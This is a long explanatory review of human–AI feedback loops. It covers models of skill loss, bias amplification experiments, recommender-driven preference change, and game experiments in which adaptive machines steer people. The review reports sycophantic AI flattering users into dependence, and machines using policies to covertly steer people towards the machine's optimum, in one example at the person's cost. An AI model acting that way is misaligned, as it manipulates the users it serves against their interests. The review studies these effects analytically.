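As an illustration, take a public forum on which programmers and AI assistants both rely for answers. Programmers can write answers or only use them. Let x be the share who write, and n the quality of the forum, from 0 to 1. We assume that writing pays better when good answers are scarce (n below one half), and that the forum improves when more than half of the programmers write. Apart from constants that set the speeds, the simplest version of the model is

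x' = x(1 − x)(1 − 2n)

n' = n(1 − n)(2x − 1)

These are the replicator equations of the filter game, with the forum in place of the filter, so x and n cycle forever in the same way. When the forum is good, people have an incentive to stop writing, and the forum then decays until writing is worth the effort again.

In the general model, the swings can also die out or grow. They die out if each option's advantage to a programmer shrinks as more programmers choose it, and grow if that advantage increases. When the swings grow, the population moves between extremes: nearly everyone stops writing, the forum collapses, nearly everyone returns, and the forum recovers. Each cycle takes longer than the last, so the population appears settled for longer and longer before it changes again.

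The programmers' payoffs move in a cycle when the model includes the forum, but someone who studied only the programmers would see the payoffs drift for no apparent reason. A changing game therefore produces lasting drift only if at least one of the changes is permanent.

### Skills that fade with AI use

A population may find it hard to reverse a loss of skill. The equations of Frigerio and colleagues show when people can become trapped in relying on AI, as in the opening section's example. Let x be the share of people who use AI and s the population's average skill at working without it. Working alone has a payoff of s and using AI a payoff of b − cx, where b is the benefit of AI and cx is the penalty for unoriginal output. If we ignore differences in skill between people, the equations are

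x' = x(1 − x)(b − cx − s) + m(1 − 2x)

s' = ε(1 − (1 − η)x − s)

The first is a replicator equation with an extra term for people who switch at random at rate m. In the second, average skill moves at a speed set by ε towards a target that depends on how many people use AI. The target is 1 if nobody does and η if everybody does, so η is the skill people keep even if they always use AI.

When skill has reached its target, the payoff from AI exceeds the payoff from working alone by b − 1 + Γx, where Γ = 1 − η − c. As adoption widens, skill loss makes AI more attractive to people who still work alone, while the loss of originality makes it less attractive. Γ is positive when the effect of skill loss is stronger. Without random switching, there are four regimes.

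| Benefit of AI | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| b is below both 1 and η + c | Everyone works alone |
| b is above both 1 and η + c | Everyone uses AI |
| b is between η + c and 1, with Γ positive | Everyone works alone or everyone uses AI, depending on the start |
| b is between 1 and η + c, with Γ negative | Some people use AI and others work alone |

With a little random switching, two stable states can still exist for some values of b if Γ is more than 8m. In their main illustration, Frigerio and colleagues use η = 0, c = 0.25 and m = 0.002, so Γ is 0.75, well above the threshold of 0.016. If AI slowly improves, most people keep working alone until b reaches about 0.925. The low-adoption state then disappears, and the population moves to near-universal use. Just before this tipping point, only about 5% of people use AI, so a survey of AI use would give little sign of the coming shift.

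If b then falls again, most people keep using AI until b drops to about 0.325. At any value in between, the outcome depends on the past (hysteresis). Returning the benefit of AI to its old level does not restore earlier skill levels, because people who have lost their skill have no reason to work alone.

Frigerio and colleagues prove that this version of the model cannot cycle. With b fixed, it always approaches a fixed point, so any lasting drift must come from a continuing change in b or another parameter.

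The risk of a trap is smaller when each person has their own skill level. People who work alone practise, so they are more skilled than the population average and less tempted to use AI. The size of this effect depends on ρ, the speed at which skills change divided by the speed at which people switch between using AI and working alone. The part of Γ that comes from skill loss shrinks from 1 − η to (1 − η)/(1 + ρ). At ρ = 1, the predicted tipping points are 0.79 and 0.96 instead of 0.325 and 0.925, which agrees well with a simulation of 4,000 individuals. When ρ exceeds about 2.8, the trap disappears.

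But a high ρ also divides the population. In simulations where about 40% of people used AI, average skill was always close to 0.6. Nearly everyone was close to that average when people switched often, but when they seldom switched, most had either almost full skill or almost none. A school or an employer that measured only average skill would miss the difference. Frigerio and colleagues cite estimates that unused cognitive skills lose half their strength in weeks to months, so they expect ρ to be small if people reconsider their use of AI every few days, and about 1 or more if they keep to one choice for months.

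In the paper's analysis, more varied AI output makes the move to AI harder to reverse, even though it sounds like a remedy for a loss of originality. This is because it lowers the penalty c that holds adoption back. In an example with ρ = 1, reducing c from 0.25 to 0.10 moves the lower tipping point from 0.79 to 0.65 but the upper one only from 0.96 to 0.95, so it hardly speeds up the move to AI. Forms of assistance that keep people practising raise η and weaken the trap directly.

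These results follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Frigerio and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which AI help with maths and reading improved people's results but could worsen their later unaided work. But the experiments were short and do not show lasting skill loss. The model also holds the AI's performance and output fixed, so only the people adapt. It assumes that practice always restores a lost skill, which may be too optimistic in some fields.

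### Does the epistemic-collapse model have a tipping point?

*Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* tries to model both sides, and describes a tipping point beyond which human cognition H, data quality Q and model capability M all get worse. The letter u stands for the share of their thinking that people hand over to AI. With the paper's constants combined, the simulated equations are

H' = k₁(1 − u) − k₂uH + r₁

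Q' = k₃H − k₄uM + r₂

M' = k₅Q − k₆uM + r₃

All the constants k are positive, and the r terms stand for outside help from education, data curation and technical innovation. The paper simulates three settings. In one, all three quantities grow, in another they level off, and in the third human cognition and data quality decline while the model settles at a low level.

The simulation shows that suitable constants can produce each of these curves, but not that growing reliance on AI tips a society from one regime to another. For any fixed u above zero, the equations have a single, stable fixed point, so even the growing run must eventually level off if its u is above zero. As u increases, the fixed point moves smoothly. For example, the resting level of H is (k₁(1 − u) + r₁)/(k₂u). The paper places its threshold where the resting level of data quality changes most sharply, but a smooth curve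 can have such a place without any tipping point.

The loop is also incomplete. M does not appear in the equation for H, and the modeller sets u, so in these equations a better or worse model has no effect on people. In the skills model, by contrast, people's reliance on AI depends on how much they benefit from it, which makes two stable states possible. The paper describes its final state as low in diversity, but none of its three variables measures diversity. It presents the model as conceptual, not as a validated account of society. Its predictions could be tested separately, including the prediction that people who rely more on AI will write with a less varied vocabulary.

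### Do people take on an AI's biases?

Experiments have measured parts of such a loop in people. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, report a series of studies with 1,401 participants. In the main one, 50 people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces for half a second at a time, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it judged 65.3% of new groups to be more sad.

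The network amplified the bias because the answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with a bias of 3 percentage points added, its bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same small bias, it classified every group as more sad. If the faces don't help predict the label, the network's best guess is always the slightly more common label.

Another 50 people first did the task alone and showed almost no bias, with 49.9% "more sad" answers. They then judged 300 groups, and after each answer they saw the network's answer and could change their own. The answers they gave before seeing the network's became more biased over time. Of these answers, 56.3% were "more sad" over the whole session (d = 0.84, conventionally a large effect) and 61.4% in the last of the six blocks.

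When the researchers ran the same chain with people in place of the network, bias did not grow significantly. They also told some participants that the network's answers came from a person, and others that a person's answers came from AI.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | "More sad" answers, first block → last block | Changed their answer when the source disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
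| AI | AI | 50.7% → 61.4% | 33% |
| AI | a person | 50.5% → 55.3% | 17% |
| people | AI | 49.0% → 54.6% | 32% |
| people | people | no significant change | 11% |

The network's stronger bias and people's belief that they were dealing with AI both contributed to the effect. The AI label mattered most for whether people immediately changed an answer.

A bias of 3.1 percentage points in the first group became 15.3 points in the network and 11.4 points in the second group's last block, a loop gain of about 3.7. The researchers did not retrain the network on the second group's answers, so nobody knows what another trip around the loop would do. The gain could not stay at 3.7 for long, because the bias cannot exceed 50 points. It might fall sooner if people who follow the AI answer more consistently, because the next network would then have less noise to exploit.

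People adopted much less of the bias in a different task. In a study with 120 people, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right, and an algorithm overestimated it by an average of 25 points. Participants' own bias rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points (d = 0.28). In a follow-up, 50 people used only the biased algorithm, and for longer, and their bias reached 5.0 points, about a fifth of the algorithm's. An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally.

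Glickman and Sharot also used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photos of financial managers, 85% of the images showed white men. Of 100 participants, some saw these images and the others saw abstract patterns. Before and after, participants looked at photos of six people of different races and genders and chose who was most likely to be a financial manager. The share who picked the white man rose from 32.4% to 38.2% after the AI images and fell from 28.4% to 27.3% after the patterns, a moderate difference between the groups (d = 0.46).

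Glickman and Sharot replicated the dot and image results in their own follow-up experiments. They did not test whether the biases last, so the studies show learning within a session but not lasting drift. In *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins worries that many experiments in this field cost too much for others to repeat. That concern applies less to these studies, because most need only an online panel and short tasks.

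Related experiments suggest that the amplification is not inevitable. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports that interaction with generative AI can reverse stereotypical bias as well as amplify it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that warnings reduced how much of an AI's bias people took on in experiments with a medical setting. Including people in a group of AI systems may also slow drift. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a study in which stories lost diversity when only AI systems revised them, while mixed groups of people and AI balanced creativity and diversity better.

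### When preferences change too

The face and dot tasks have correct answers, so we can tell when people have got worse at them, but preferences have no correct answer to check against. Suppose a viewer values a day of varied videos at 6 and a day of celebrity gossip at 3. After a recommender shows mostly gossip for a year, the viewer values gossip at 8 and variety at 2.

Both situations can be stable. A viewer with the old tastes would not want to switch from variety to gossip, and a viewer with the new tastes would not want to switch back. The usual way to judge an equilibrium is to compare its payoffs with those of the alternatives. That comparison gives no single answer here, because the loop has changed the tastes that determine the payoffs. The viewer has lost 3 points a day by the old tastes and gained 6 by the new ones.

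Each obvious way to choose a standard has a drawback. If only the original tastes count, a recommender that teaches someone to love opera counts as harmful. If only the final tastes count, a recommender can succeed by making people want whatever is easiest to supply. Adding up satisfaction as it occurs has a similar problem, since 8 points a day for gossip beats 6 for variety. We could allow only changes that both the old and the new self approve of, but this would rule out many changes that people are later glad of. We could also compare the result with how tastes would have developed without the AI, but nobody can observe that.

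Micah Carroll and co-authors studied this problem formally in 2024, using a model in which an AI's actions can change the reward function it is supposed to serve. They compared eight definitions of acting in a person's interest. Each either allowed influence that seems undesirable or was so strict that it ruled out useful actions. They concluded that there may be no straightforward solution.

The skills model avoids this problem because it measures payoffs on the same scale throughout, so everyone who ends up with 0.35 instead of 1 is worse off on that scale. In real loops, skills and preferences may change together. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and co-authors of sycophantic AI, which flatters users and agrees with them too readily. The sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair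 conflicts, but it also increased their trust in the AI, their preference for it and their dependence on it. A company that judged its assistant by users' ratings alone could therefore mistake this change for an improvement.

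## How do the AI's speed and foresight change where the loop ends?

When a loop changes people's tastes, we may not be able to say which outcome is better for them. An experimenter can avoid this problem by giving each participant a fixed goal of keeping a score low. Chasnov and colleagues did this in three experiments, starting with the one with the bar on a screen. They used the same game throughout and changed only how the machine adapted. Each experiment had its own group of 20 people, and all the data date from 2020. The journal version appeared in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025, and the preprint gives the derivations and statistical tests.

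### The game and its possible outcomes

The person moves a cursor left or right to set h, between −1 and 1, and the machine sets its hidden action m. The costs of the person (H), which the height of the bar shows, and of the machine (M) are

c_H = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

c_M = ½m² + h² − hm

The person's cost is zero at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, so over the range of play, the person benefits when m rises. The machine's cost can also be written as ½(m − h)² + ½h², so it is low when m is close to h and h is close to zero, and it is zero when both actions are zero.

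We find each player's best response by setting the slope of their cost with respect to their own action to zero. This gives h = m/3 − 2/15 for the person and m = h for the machine. The two lines cross at the Nash equilibrium, h = m = −0.2. The loop gain is 1/3, so repeated best responses converge to the equilibrium.

The outcome changes if the machine follows the person instantly. Then m always equals h, and the person's cost becomes 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader (here the person), chooses knowing how the other will respond.

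| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Person leads (Stackelberg) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectural variations | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine leads with a single action | −0.16 | −0.08 | 0.108 | 0.016 |
| Machine leads with a policy (reverse Stackelberg) | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

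The experiments covered all of these outcomes except the one in which the machine leads with a single action.

### Why a fast machine lets the person lead

In the first experiment, the machine used gradient descent at seven speeds. The slope of its cost with respect to its own action m is m − h, so each of its 60 updates per second closed a fraction α of the gap between m and h. The speeds ranged from α = 0, where m stayed at −0.2, to α = 1, where m always equalled h. Each person played two 40-second trials at each speed, in random order. The program sometimes swapped left and right so that people could not just memorise a good position.

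People's actions did not differ significantly from the Nash equilibrium at α = 0 (P = 0.20, with significance set at P ≤ 0.05) or from the Stackelberg equilibrium at α = 1 (P = 0.49). They were clearly different from the Stackelberg equilibrium at α = 0 and from the Nash equilibrium at α = 1. The result at α = 0 is less surprising, because the machine was fixed at its Nash action and people only had to find their best response to it.

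A person might move the cursor slightly to the right, wait a moment and check whether the bar has shrunk. If the machine is slow, it has hardly moved and the bar shows only the effect of the person's own move, but if it is fast, it has already followed and the bar also shows the benefit of a higher m. The person can therefore lead a fast machine without knowing that it responds to them.

We can put this into a formula. Suppose the machine has closed a share φ of the gap by the time the person judges the move. The person stops moving when a small step no longer changes the cost, which happens at

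h = m = (11φ − 5)/(25 + 5φ)

This gives the Nash equilibrium when φ = 0 and the Stackelberg equilibrium when φ = 1. The table shows what the formula predicts if people judge each move after half a second, a value assumed for illustration.

| α | Time for the machine to close half the gap | Share of the gap closed in half a second | Predicted resting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 0% | −0.20 |
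| 0.003 | 3.9 s | 9% | −0.16 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 s | 26% | −0.08 |
| 0.03 | 0.4 s | 60% | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 s | 96% | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 s | 100% | 0.20 |
| 1 | at once | 100% | 0.20 |

What counts as a fast machine therefore depends on how long people wait before they judge a change.

A follow-up, *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024), supports this account. The researchers used versions of the game in which the person, the machine or both controlled two numbers, with 30 people per version. Play again moved from the Nash equilibrium towards the Stackelberg equilibrium as the machine adapted faster. The researchers also simulated a person who compares two nearby actions, each after the machine has made ten updates. This model reproduced the shift even when the person controlled 64 numbers and the machine 128.

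In the follow-up, the machine's cost was lowest at a medium speed. The formula shows how this can happen. As φ rises from 0 to 1, the resting point moves from −0.2 to 0.2, passing through the machine's own optimum at zero. In the original game, it reaches zero when φ is 5/11. A faster machine matches the person's current action better, but it doesn't account for how its matching changes the person's next action. Beyond a certain speed, it follows the person away from its own optimum.

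Being slow doesn't make the machine a leader either. A slow machine that descends its own cost also treats the person's action as given, so it ends at the Nash equilibrium. To lead, it would have to account for the person's best response, h = m/3 − 2/15, when choosing m. Its best single action would then be −0.08, which would reduce its cost from 0.020 to 0.016. To lead, a player therefore needs either some foresight or another player who reacts without any.

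### What people see also matters

Isa and colleagues showed another 30 people a 7 × 7 grid of dots around the cursor, shaded to show the cost at each nearby position, instead of a circle whose size showed the current cost. With this extra information, people's actions shifted back towards the Nash equilibrium, although a faster machine still moved them towards the Stackelberg equilibrium.

The extra information from the dots can lead people away from the better outcome because the dots showed how good each position would be assuming the machine stayed where it was. Someone who moves towards the lightest dot is therefore best-responding to the machine's current action, which is how play reaches the Nash equilibrium. When the machine is fast, the dots change as soon as the person moves, and Isa and colleagues suggest that people then pay more attention to the colour at the cursor.

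The comparison may be flawed because the circle experiment ran at 60 samples per second and the dot experiment at 24. If the machine updated once per sample, as the published algorithm suggests, it adapted 2.5 times more slowly in the dot experiment. That alone would push play towards the Nash equilibrium at the slow and medium speeds.

### A machine that estimates the person's response

In Chasnov and colleagues' second experiment, the machine adjusted a policy between trials instead of a single action. The policy was a rule that gave the machine's action, m, as a function of the person's action, h. To estimate how the person responds, the machine ran trials in pairs, playing m = Lh in the first and m = Lh + δ in the second, where δ is a small constant. It then divided the change in the person's typical action by the change in its own. This estimates the slope of the person's response without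 requiring knowledge of the person's cost.

The machine started with L = 1, which means it followed the person exactly. In theory, the person's response slope is then −0.2, so the person lowers h when the machine pushes m up. By contrast, the person's best response to a fixed m has a slope of +1/3. The sign changes because a person who leads keeps h higher than they otherwise would to pull m up, and they have less reason to do so if the machine raises m anyway.

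The machine then switched to the policy that would be best for it if the person's response slope stayed at the estimated value. With an estimate of −0.2, the new L is about 1.17. The person responds differently to this policy, so the machine estimates the slope again. Over ten rounds, L should rise from 1 to 1.17, 1.26, 1.30 and on towards 1.35, with the remaining distance roughly halving each round. The loop gain is therefore about one half, and the loop now settles on a policy rather than an action.

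At the end of this process, each side has a correct belief about the other's response slope and the best policy given that belief. Game theorists call this a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, where a conjecture is a belief about how the other player will react. In this game, the machine's cost more than doubles, from 0.020 to 0.043, while the person's falls from 0.080 to 0.060.

The machine loses because it doesn't look far enough ahead. It treats the slope of the person's response as fixed, although that slope depends on the machine's own policy. The machine correctly estimates that the person moves left when m goes up, and it benefits when h is closer to zero, so it responds to h more steeply. The steeper policy gives the person more influence over m, so the person now gains more by moving right and moves further right.

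The measured response slopes and policies changed significantly over the ten rounds and ended close to the predicted values. The preprint's main text describes the shift in actions as not significant, but its table of tests shows that the final actions differed significantly from the starting equilibrium and also from the predicted end point (P = 0.02). Chasnov's dissertation on the same experiment calls the shift significant, and the tests support this. People moved in the predicted direction but stopped slightly short.

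### How a policy works as an incentive

In the third experiment, the machine again ran trials in pairs, this time with two slightly different values of L. It compared its own costs in the two trials and changed L in the direction that reduced them. This is gradient descent on the policy instead of the action. It accounts for the person's response without estimating it, because that response has already affected the costs that the machine compares.

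In theory, L falls from 1 to 5/11, or about 0.45, and play moves to the machine's optimum at h = m = 0. The person ends up there because it has become their best available position. Suppose both actions are zero and the person moves slightly to the right. The move itself raises the person's cost at a rate of 2/15, but it also raises m by L times as much, which lowers the cost at a rate of (22/75)L. The two effects cancel when L is 5/11. If L were larger, the person could lower their cost by moving right, and if it were smaller, by moving left.

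By choosing how far it will follow the person, the machine sets how much the person gains from each move. It can therefore lead someone who only tries to keep the bar small to stop where the machine's cost is lowest. This is a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader commits to a policy and the follower chooses an action in response. Committing to a policy reduces the machine's cost to zero, whereas the best single action reduces it only to 0.016.

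This method works only if the person's cost depends on m, since otherwise no reaction by the machine can reward or punish a move. The target must also be the lowest point of the person's cost along the machine's policy.

People's actions moved significantly away from the Stackelberg equilibrium. In the last round, neither the person's action (P = 0.07) nor the machine's (P = 0.06) still differed significantly from the machine's optimum, though both P values were close to the significance threshold. The policy had not quite reached that optimum, because L was still significantly above 5/11.

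The number of observations behind these tests is also uncertain. The preprint reports 20 participants, but its test statistics and effect sizes for this experiment are consistent with each other only if each test used ten values. A test with so few values can easily miss a real difference, so the experiment is good evidence that the machine steered people towards its optimum, but weaker evidence that it brought them all the way there.

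Chasnov and colleagues ran several variations of the experiment. In one, the machine started with L = 0, so it did not react to the person at first. In another, they placed the machine's optimum at nine different points. They also repeated all three experiments with non-quadratic costs. In each variation, play moved towards the outcome the theory predicted.

### Is it bad for the person to be steered?

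In this game, the person's loss was 0.080 when they led, 0.096 when the machine steered them, and 0.144 at the Nash equilibrium. Someone playing against a slow, short-sighted machine would therefore do better than at the Nash equilibrium if the machine started to steer them, and so would the machine.

Only one part of this ranking holds more generally. If the follower always has a single best response, a leader can never do worse than at a Nash equilibrium, because the leader can always choose its Nash action and the follower will respond with its own. A person who is being steered has no such guarantee, and how well they do depends on where the machine's optimum lies.

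For example, suppose the machine's cost is changed to ½(m − h)² + ½(h + 0.5)², which is lowest when both actions are −0.5. The machine's best response is still m = h, so the Nash equilibrium and the person-led Stackelberg equilibrium do not move. But at the machine's new optimum, the person's cost is 0.276, almost twice as high as at the Nash equilibrium. The machine can hold the person there with the policy m = −0.5 − (5/9)(h + 0.5), because any other position then makes the bar taller.

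The person could not tell from the screen which of these games they were in. In both, they would try nearby positions, find that none was better and reasonably conclude that they had solved the task. To notice the problem, they would have to compare this machine with another one or with no machine. Participants in the experiments could not switch machines, but users of a real product sometimes can, which limits how much worse off a company can make them.

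### When both sides reason about policies

The machine in the third experiment could steer people because it adjusted its policy while they adjusted only their actions. A person could try to steer the machine in the same way. Someone who noticed that the machine was testing different values of L could deliberately move far from zero whenever L was low. This would raise the machine's cost at low values of L, so the machine would learn to avoid them. The person would accept a taller bar for a few trials in return for a better policy from the machine later.

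But a machine could anticipate this too, for instance by observing how people respond over many trials instead of two. The person could then take that into account, and so on without end. Chasnov and colleagues did not observe such a regress, and suggest that limited computing power on both sides may have prevented it. Simpler possible explanations are that people could not see the machine's action, received the same $2 however well they did, and played for less than 15 minutes.

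Consistent conjectures are one way to end the regress in theory, because neither side has a reason to revise its beliefs. But they do not lead to a particularly good outcome. For example, both costs would be lower at h = 0.25 and m = 0.39 than at the equilibrium in the second experiment. The game also has another, unstable equilibrium with consistent conjectures, so consistency alone does not determine where play ends.

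In practice, the regress probably stops at the highest level the less sophisticated side reaches. A company can compare policies across millions of users, while each user sees only their own results. The machine's advantage in the third experiment came from this kind of comparison, not from speed.

### The same method in the person's service

A machine can also use policies to find out what is best for the person. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025), the person and the machine had the same cost, but only the person could see it. The machine had to find the actions that minimise it by watching what the person did.

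It did so with two kinds of trial. In one, the machine held m fixed at its current estimate of the best value, and the person's choice showed which h was best for that m. In the other, m moved one for one with h, so the person could change m by moving the cursor. If m was too high, the person would lower it, even though this also moved h away from its best value. The machine then used the m the person had settled on as its new estimate.

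The cost was ½h² + ½m², which is lowest when both actions are zero. Suppose the machine correctly estimates the best h but estimates the best m as 0.6. If m changes by the same amount as h, the person minimizes the cost by choosing h = −0.3, which makes m = 0.3. The machine's new estimate of the best m is 0.3, and in theory the error continues to halve in each round.

In the simplest version, 80 people, ten at each of eight starting points, played ten rounds of two 10-second trials. The machine's estimates quickly approached the optimum from all eight points, closely matching a simulation. Three more groups of 20 people played versions in which one or both sides controlled two numbers, and the estimates converged there too. But the cost function was easy, because the best h was the same whatever the machine did. Isa and colleagues mention that the method also worked in pilot experiments with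 the more complicated cost functions of the earlier studies.

Both this machine and the one that steered people varied the slope of a policy and measured what happened. They differed in whose cost function they were set up to reduce. Even a machine built to help finds only the minimum of the cost function that people's actions imply. If people click on things they later regret, the method would lead them to more such things.

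### Devices that adapt to the body and the brain

All these experiments used a cursor, one or two numbers per side and a cost that people could see on a screen. In everyday life, people often have to work out for themselves how well they are doing, and they may take much longer to judge a change. Isa and colleagues propose testing their method on exoskeletons, wearable frames that help people move. People walk in ways that save energy, and researchers can measure the energy they use from their breathing, so the cost would come from the person's body instead of the experimenter.

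Earlier work on movement suggests that the Nash equilibrium is a reasonable first guess for where such games end. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) turned the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game into physical tasks. Pairs of people mostly ended at Nash equilibria, but individuals who played both sides, one with each hand, found cooperative solutions.

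*Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes a robot that helps people move their wrists and, unlike the machines above, estimates the person's cost while they work together. In one experiment, 20 people alternated between two-minute trials with the robot and one-minute trials without it. In a representative participant's trials, the estimate settled after about 20 seconds. This shows that such a loop can settle quickly in a physical task, but the estimate may still have been wrong, because the person was adapting to the robot at the same time.

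The same problem is stronger in brain–machine interfaces, which use a program called a decoder to turn brain signals into movements of a cursor or robotic arm. The decoder learns what the user's signals mean, while the user learns to produce signals that the decoder can translate accurately. Madduri, Burden and Orsborn proposed a game-theoretic model of these interfaces in 2021, but Chasnov and colleagues point out that its account of how people adapt was assumed rather than tested.

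*A theoretical framework for brain–computer interfaces* predicts that performance rises quickly, then levels off as the decoder extracts nearly all the information the recorded signals can carry about the user's intentions. This prediction is theoretical, and a plateau would not show which equilibrium the user and decoder had reached. In the cursor game, performance would level off at either the Nash or the Stackelberg equilibrium, although the person's cost is 80% higher at the Nash equilibrium. A more informative test would change only the decoder's update speed and measure whether the same users end up with different signals and effort levels.

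## How do people play against learning programs in repeated games and markets?

In the cursor game, people adapted to a machine whose actions they could not see. When people can see what a program did after every round, they can work out how it reacts and try to change what it does next. Economists call this strategic teaching, in which a player accepts a lower payoff now to influence how the other side plays later.

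### Teaching a program to back down

In *Rage Against the Machines*, Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008; journal version 2010) tested whether people do this in a two-firm Cournot market. The 681 participants, most of them online, each played 40 rounds against one of five programs. They knew they faced a program but not which rule it followed. One program best-responded to the person's last output, another used fictitious play, and a third copied whichever firm had earned more in the last round. The fourth used reinforcement learning. The fifth learned by trial and error, changing its output in the same direction as long as its profit rose. The researchers added random errors to every rule except reinforcement learning, which is already random.

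A firm that produces q while its rival produces r earns (108 − q − r)·q, as long as the price stays above zero. Its best response is therefore to produce (108 − r)/2. At the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 36 and earns 1,296 per round.

Suppose a person at this equilibrium plays against the program that best-responds to the last move, and raises output to 54. The program still produces 36 in that round, so the person earns only (108 − 54 − 36)·54 = 972, a loss of 324 compared with the equilibrium. In the next round the program cuts its output to (108 − 54)/2 = 27, and the person earns 1,458, which is 162 more than at the equilibrium. If the person keeps producing 54, two such rounds recover the loss, and each later round adds a gain of 162. Outputs of 54 and 27 are the Stackelberg outcome with the person as leader.

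To stay there, the person has to resist switching to an output that would earn more in the short term. When the program produces 27, an output of 40 would earn 1,640, but the program would then raise its output to 34. The most successful person against this program produced 55 in all 40 rounds. Another participant found a better strategy, which was to cycle through four outputs.

| Person's output | Program's output | Price minus cost | Person's profit |
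|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −1 | −108 |
| 70 | 0 | 38 | 2,660 |
| 54 | 19 | 35 | 1,890 |
| 42 | 27 | 39 | 1,638 |

The person first floods the market, which drives the program out for a round, and then takes large profits while the program returns. This earns an average of 1,520 per round, compared with 1,522 for the best possible cycle of whole numbers. The participant commented afterwards, "tricked him".

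Few people were this inventive, but many tried to lead. Among people playing the best-responding program for the first time, 19% produced at least 50 units in 36 or more of the 40 rounds, and 32% did so when they played it again. Across all five programs, people produced 48 units on average, a third more than at the Nash equilibrium. When people played each other in a similar experiment, they produced 9% less than at the equilibrium. Dürsch and colleagues suggest that people may care less about being fair to a program, or may expect another person to be harder to fool.

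Part of the aggression came from the setting, because online participants competed only for a place on a high-score list. In the laboratory, people paid according to their profits produced 42 units on average, while those paid a flat fee produced 48.

Dürsch and colleagues conclude that people could exploit every program except the imitator, in the sense that people earned much more than the program did. Even so, first-time players averaged slightly less than the Nash profit against the programs that used best response, fictitious play, and trial and error. People who played again earned more than the Nash profit against best response and fictitious play. Teaching fictitious play takes patience, because each new round changes its record of past play only a little.

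The highest profits came from luck. Nine of the ten best results were against reinforcement learning programs, which sometimes happened to settle on a very low output. The top player earned 2,117 per round because the program got stuck at an output of about 10 units.

The imitator was hard to beat because the firm that produces more also earns more whenever the price exceeds the cost. If both produce 36 and the person raises output to 54, the person earns 972 and the program 648, so the program copies them. Both then produce 54, the price falls to cost and neither earns anything. If the person then cuts output to 27, the program earns twice as much as they do and keeps producing 54. People earned less than half as much against the imitator as they did against best response, fictitious play, or trial and error, but the imitator earned little as well. The fictitious-play program earned the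 most of the five, even though people exploited it.

Leading with high output is profitable in a market because a rival that expects it cuts its own output. In zero-sum games, a person has to predict the program instead. Dürsch and colleagues summarise two experiments with zero-sum games. In Shachat and Swarthout's, people played much the same way against people and against learning programs. The programs responded when people departed from equilibrium, but gained little from it. In Coricelli's, people exploited a biased version of fictitious play.

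### Strategies that extort cooperation

A program can also exploit people. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0. In a single round, defecting is always better, but in a repeated game each player can decide whether to cooperate based on what the other did earlier.

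William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012 that one player can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' average scores. According to *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, the player needs to remember only the last round to do this. The table shows one such strategy, which two later experiments used.

| Last round | Program's chance of cooperating next | Change from what it just did (cooperate = 1, defect = 0) | (Program's score − 1) − 3 × (person's score − 1) |
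|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 9/13 | −4/13 | −4 |
| Only the program cooperated | 0 | −13/13 | −13 |
| Only the person cooperated | 7/13 | +7/13 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over a long game, the changes in the third column must average zero, because the share of rounds in which the program cooperates cannot keep rising or falling. In every row, the number in the last column is exactly 13 times the change, so it must average zero too. In the long run, therefore,

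program's average score − 1 = 3 × (person's average score − 1)

whatever the person does. For every point the person gains above the score for mutual defection, the program gains three. Someone who always defects scores 1, and so does the program. Someone who always cooperates scores 1.91, the most they can get, while the program scores 3.73, which is more than the 3 it would get from constant mutual cooperation. As with the policies that steered people in the cursor game, the person serves the program's interest by pursuing their own.

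A generous strategy works the same way with a different fixed point. It keeps the person's shortfall from 3 at a third of the program's. If the person always cooperates, both score 3, and if the person always defects, the person scores 2.23 and the program 0.69. A person who switches from always defecting to always cooperating therefore gains 0.77 points per round against the generous program and 0.91 against the extortionate one. If people cared only about their own score, they should cooperate with an extortionate program at least as readily as with a generous one.

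### Do people give in to extortion?

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students each play 60 rounds against one of four programs, which were strongly extortionate, mildly extortionate, strongly generous or mildly generous. The students were not told in the instructions whether their opponent was a person or a program, and each point was worth 10 cents.

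Both extortionate programs earned more than the people they played, and both generous programs earned less, as the theory predicts. But the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones, because people cooperated with them in 68% of rounds, compared with 34% for the extortionate programs. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. With the extortionate programs, it rose only from 30% to 40%, not a significant change. A third of the people who faced an extortionate program never cooperated in the last ten rounds.

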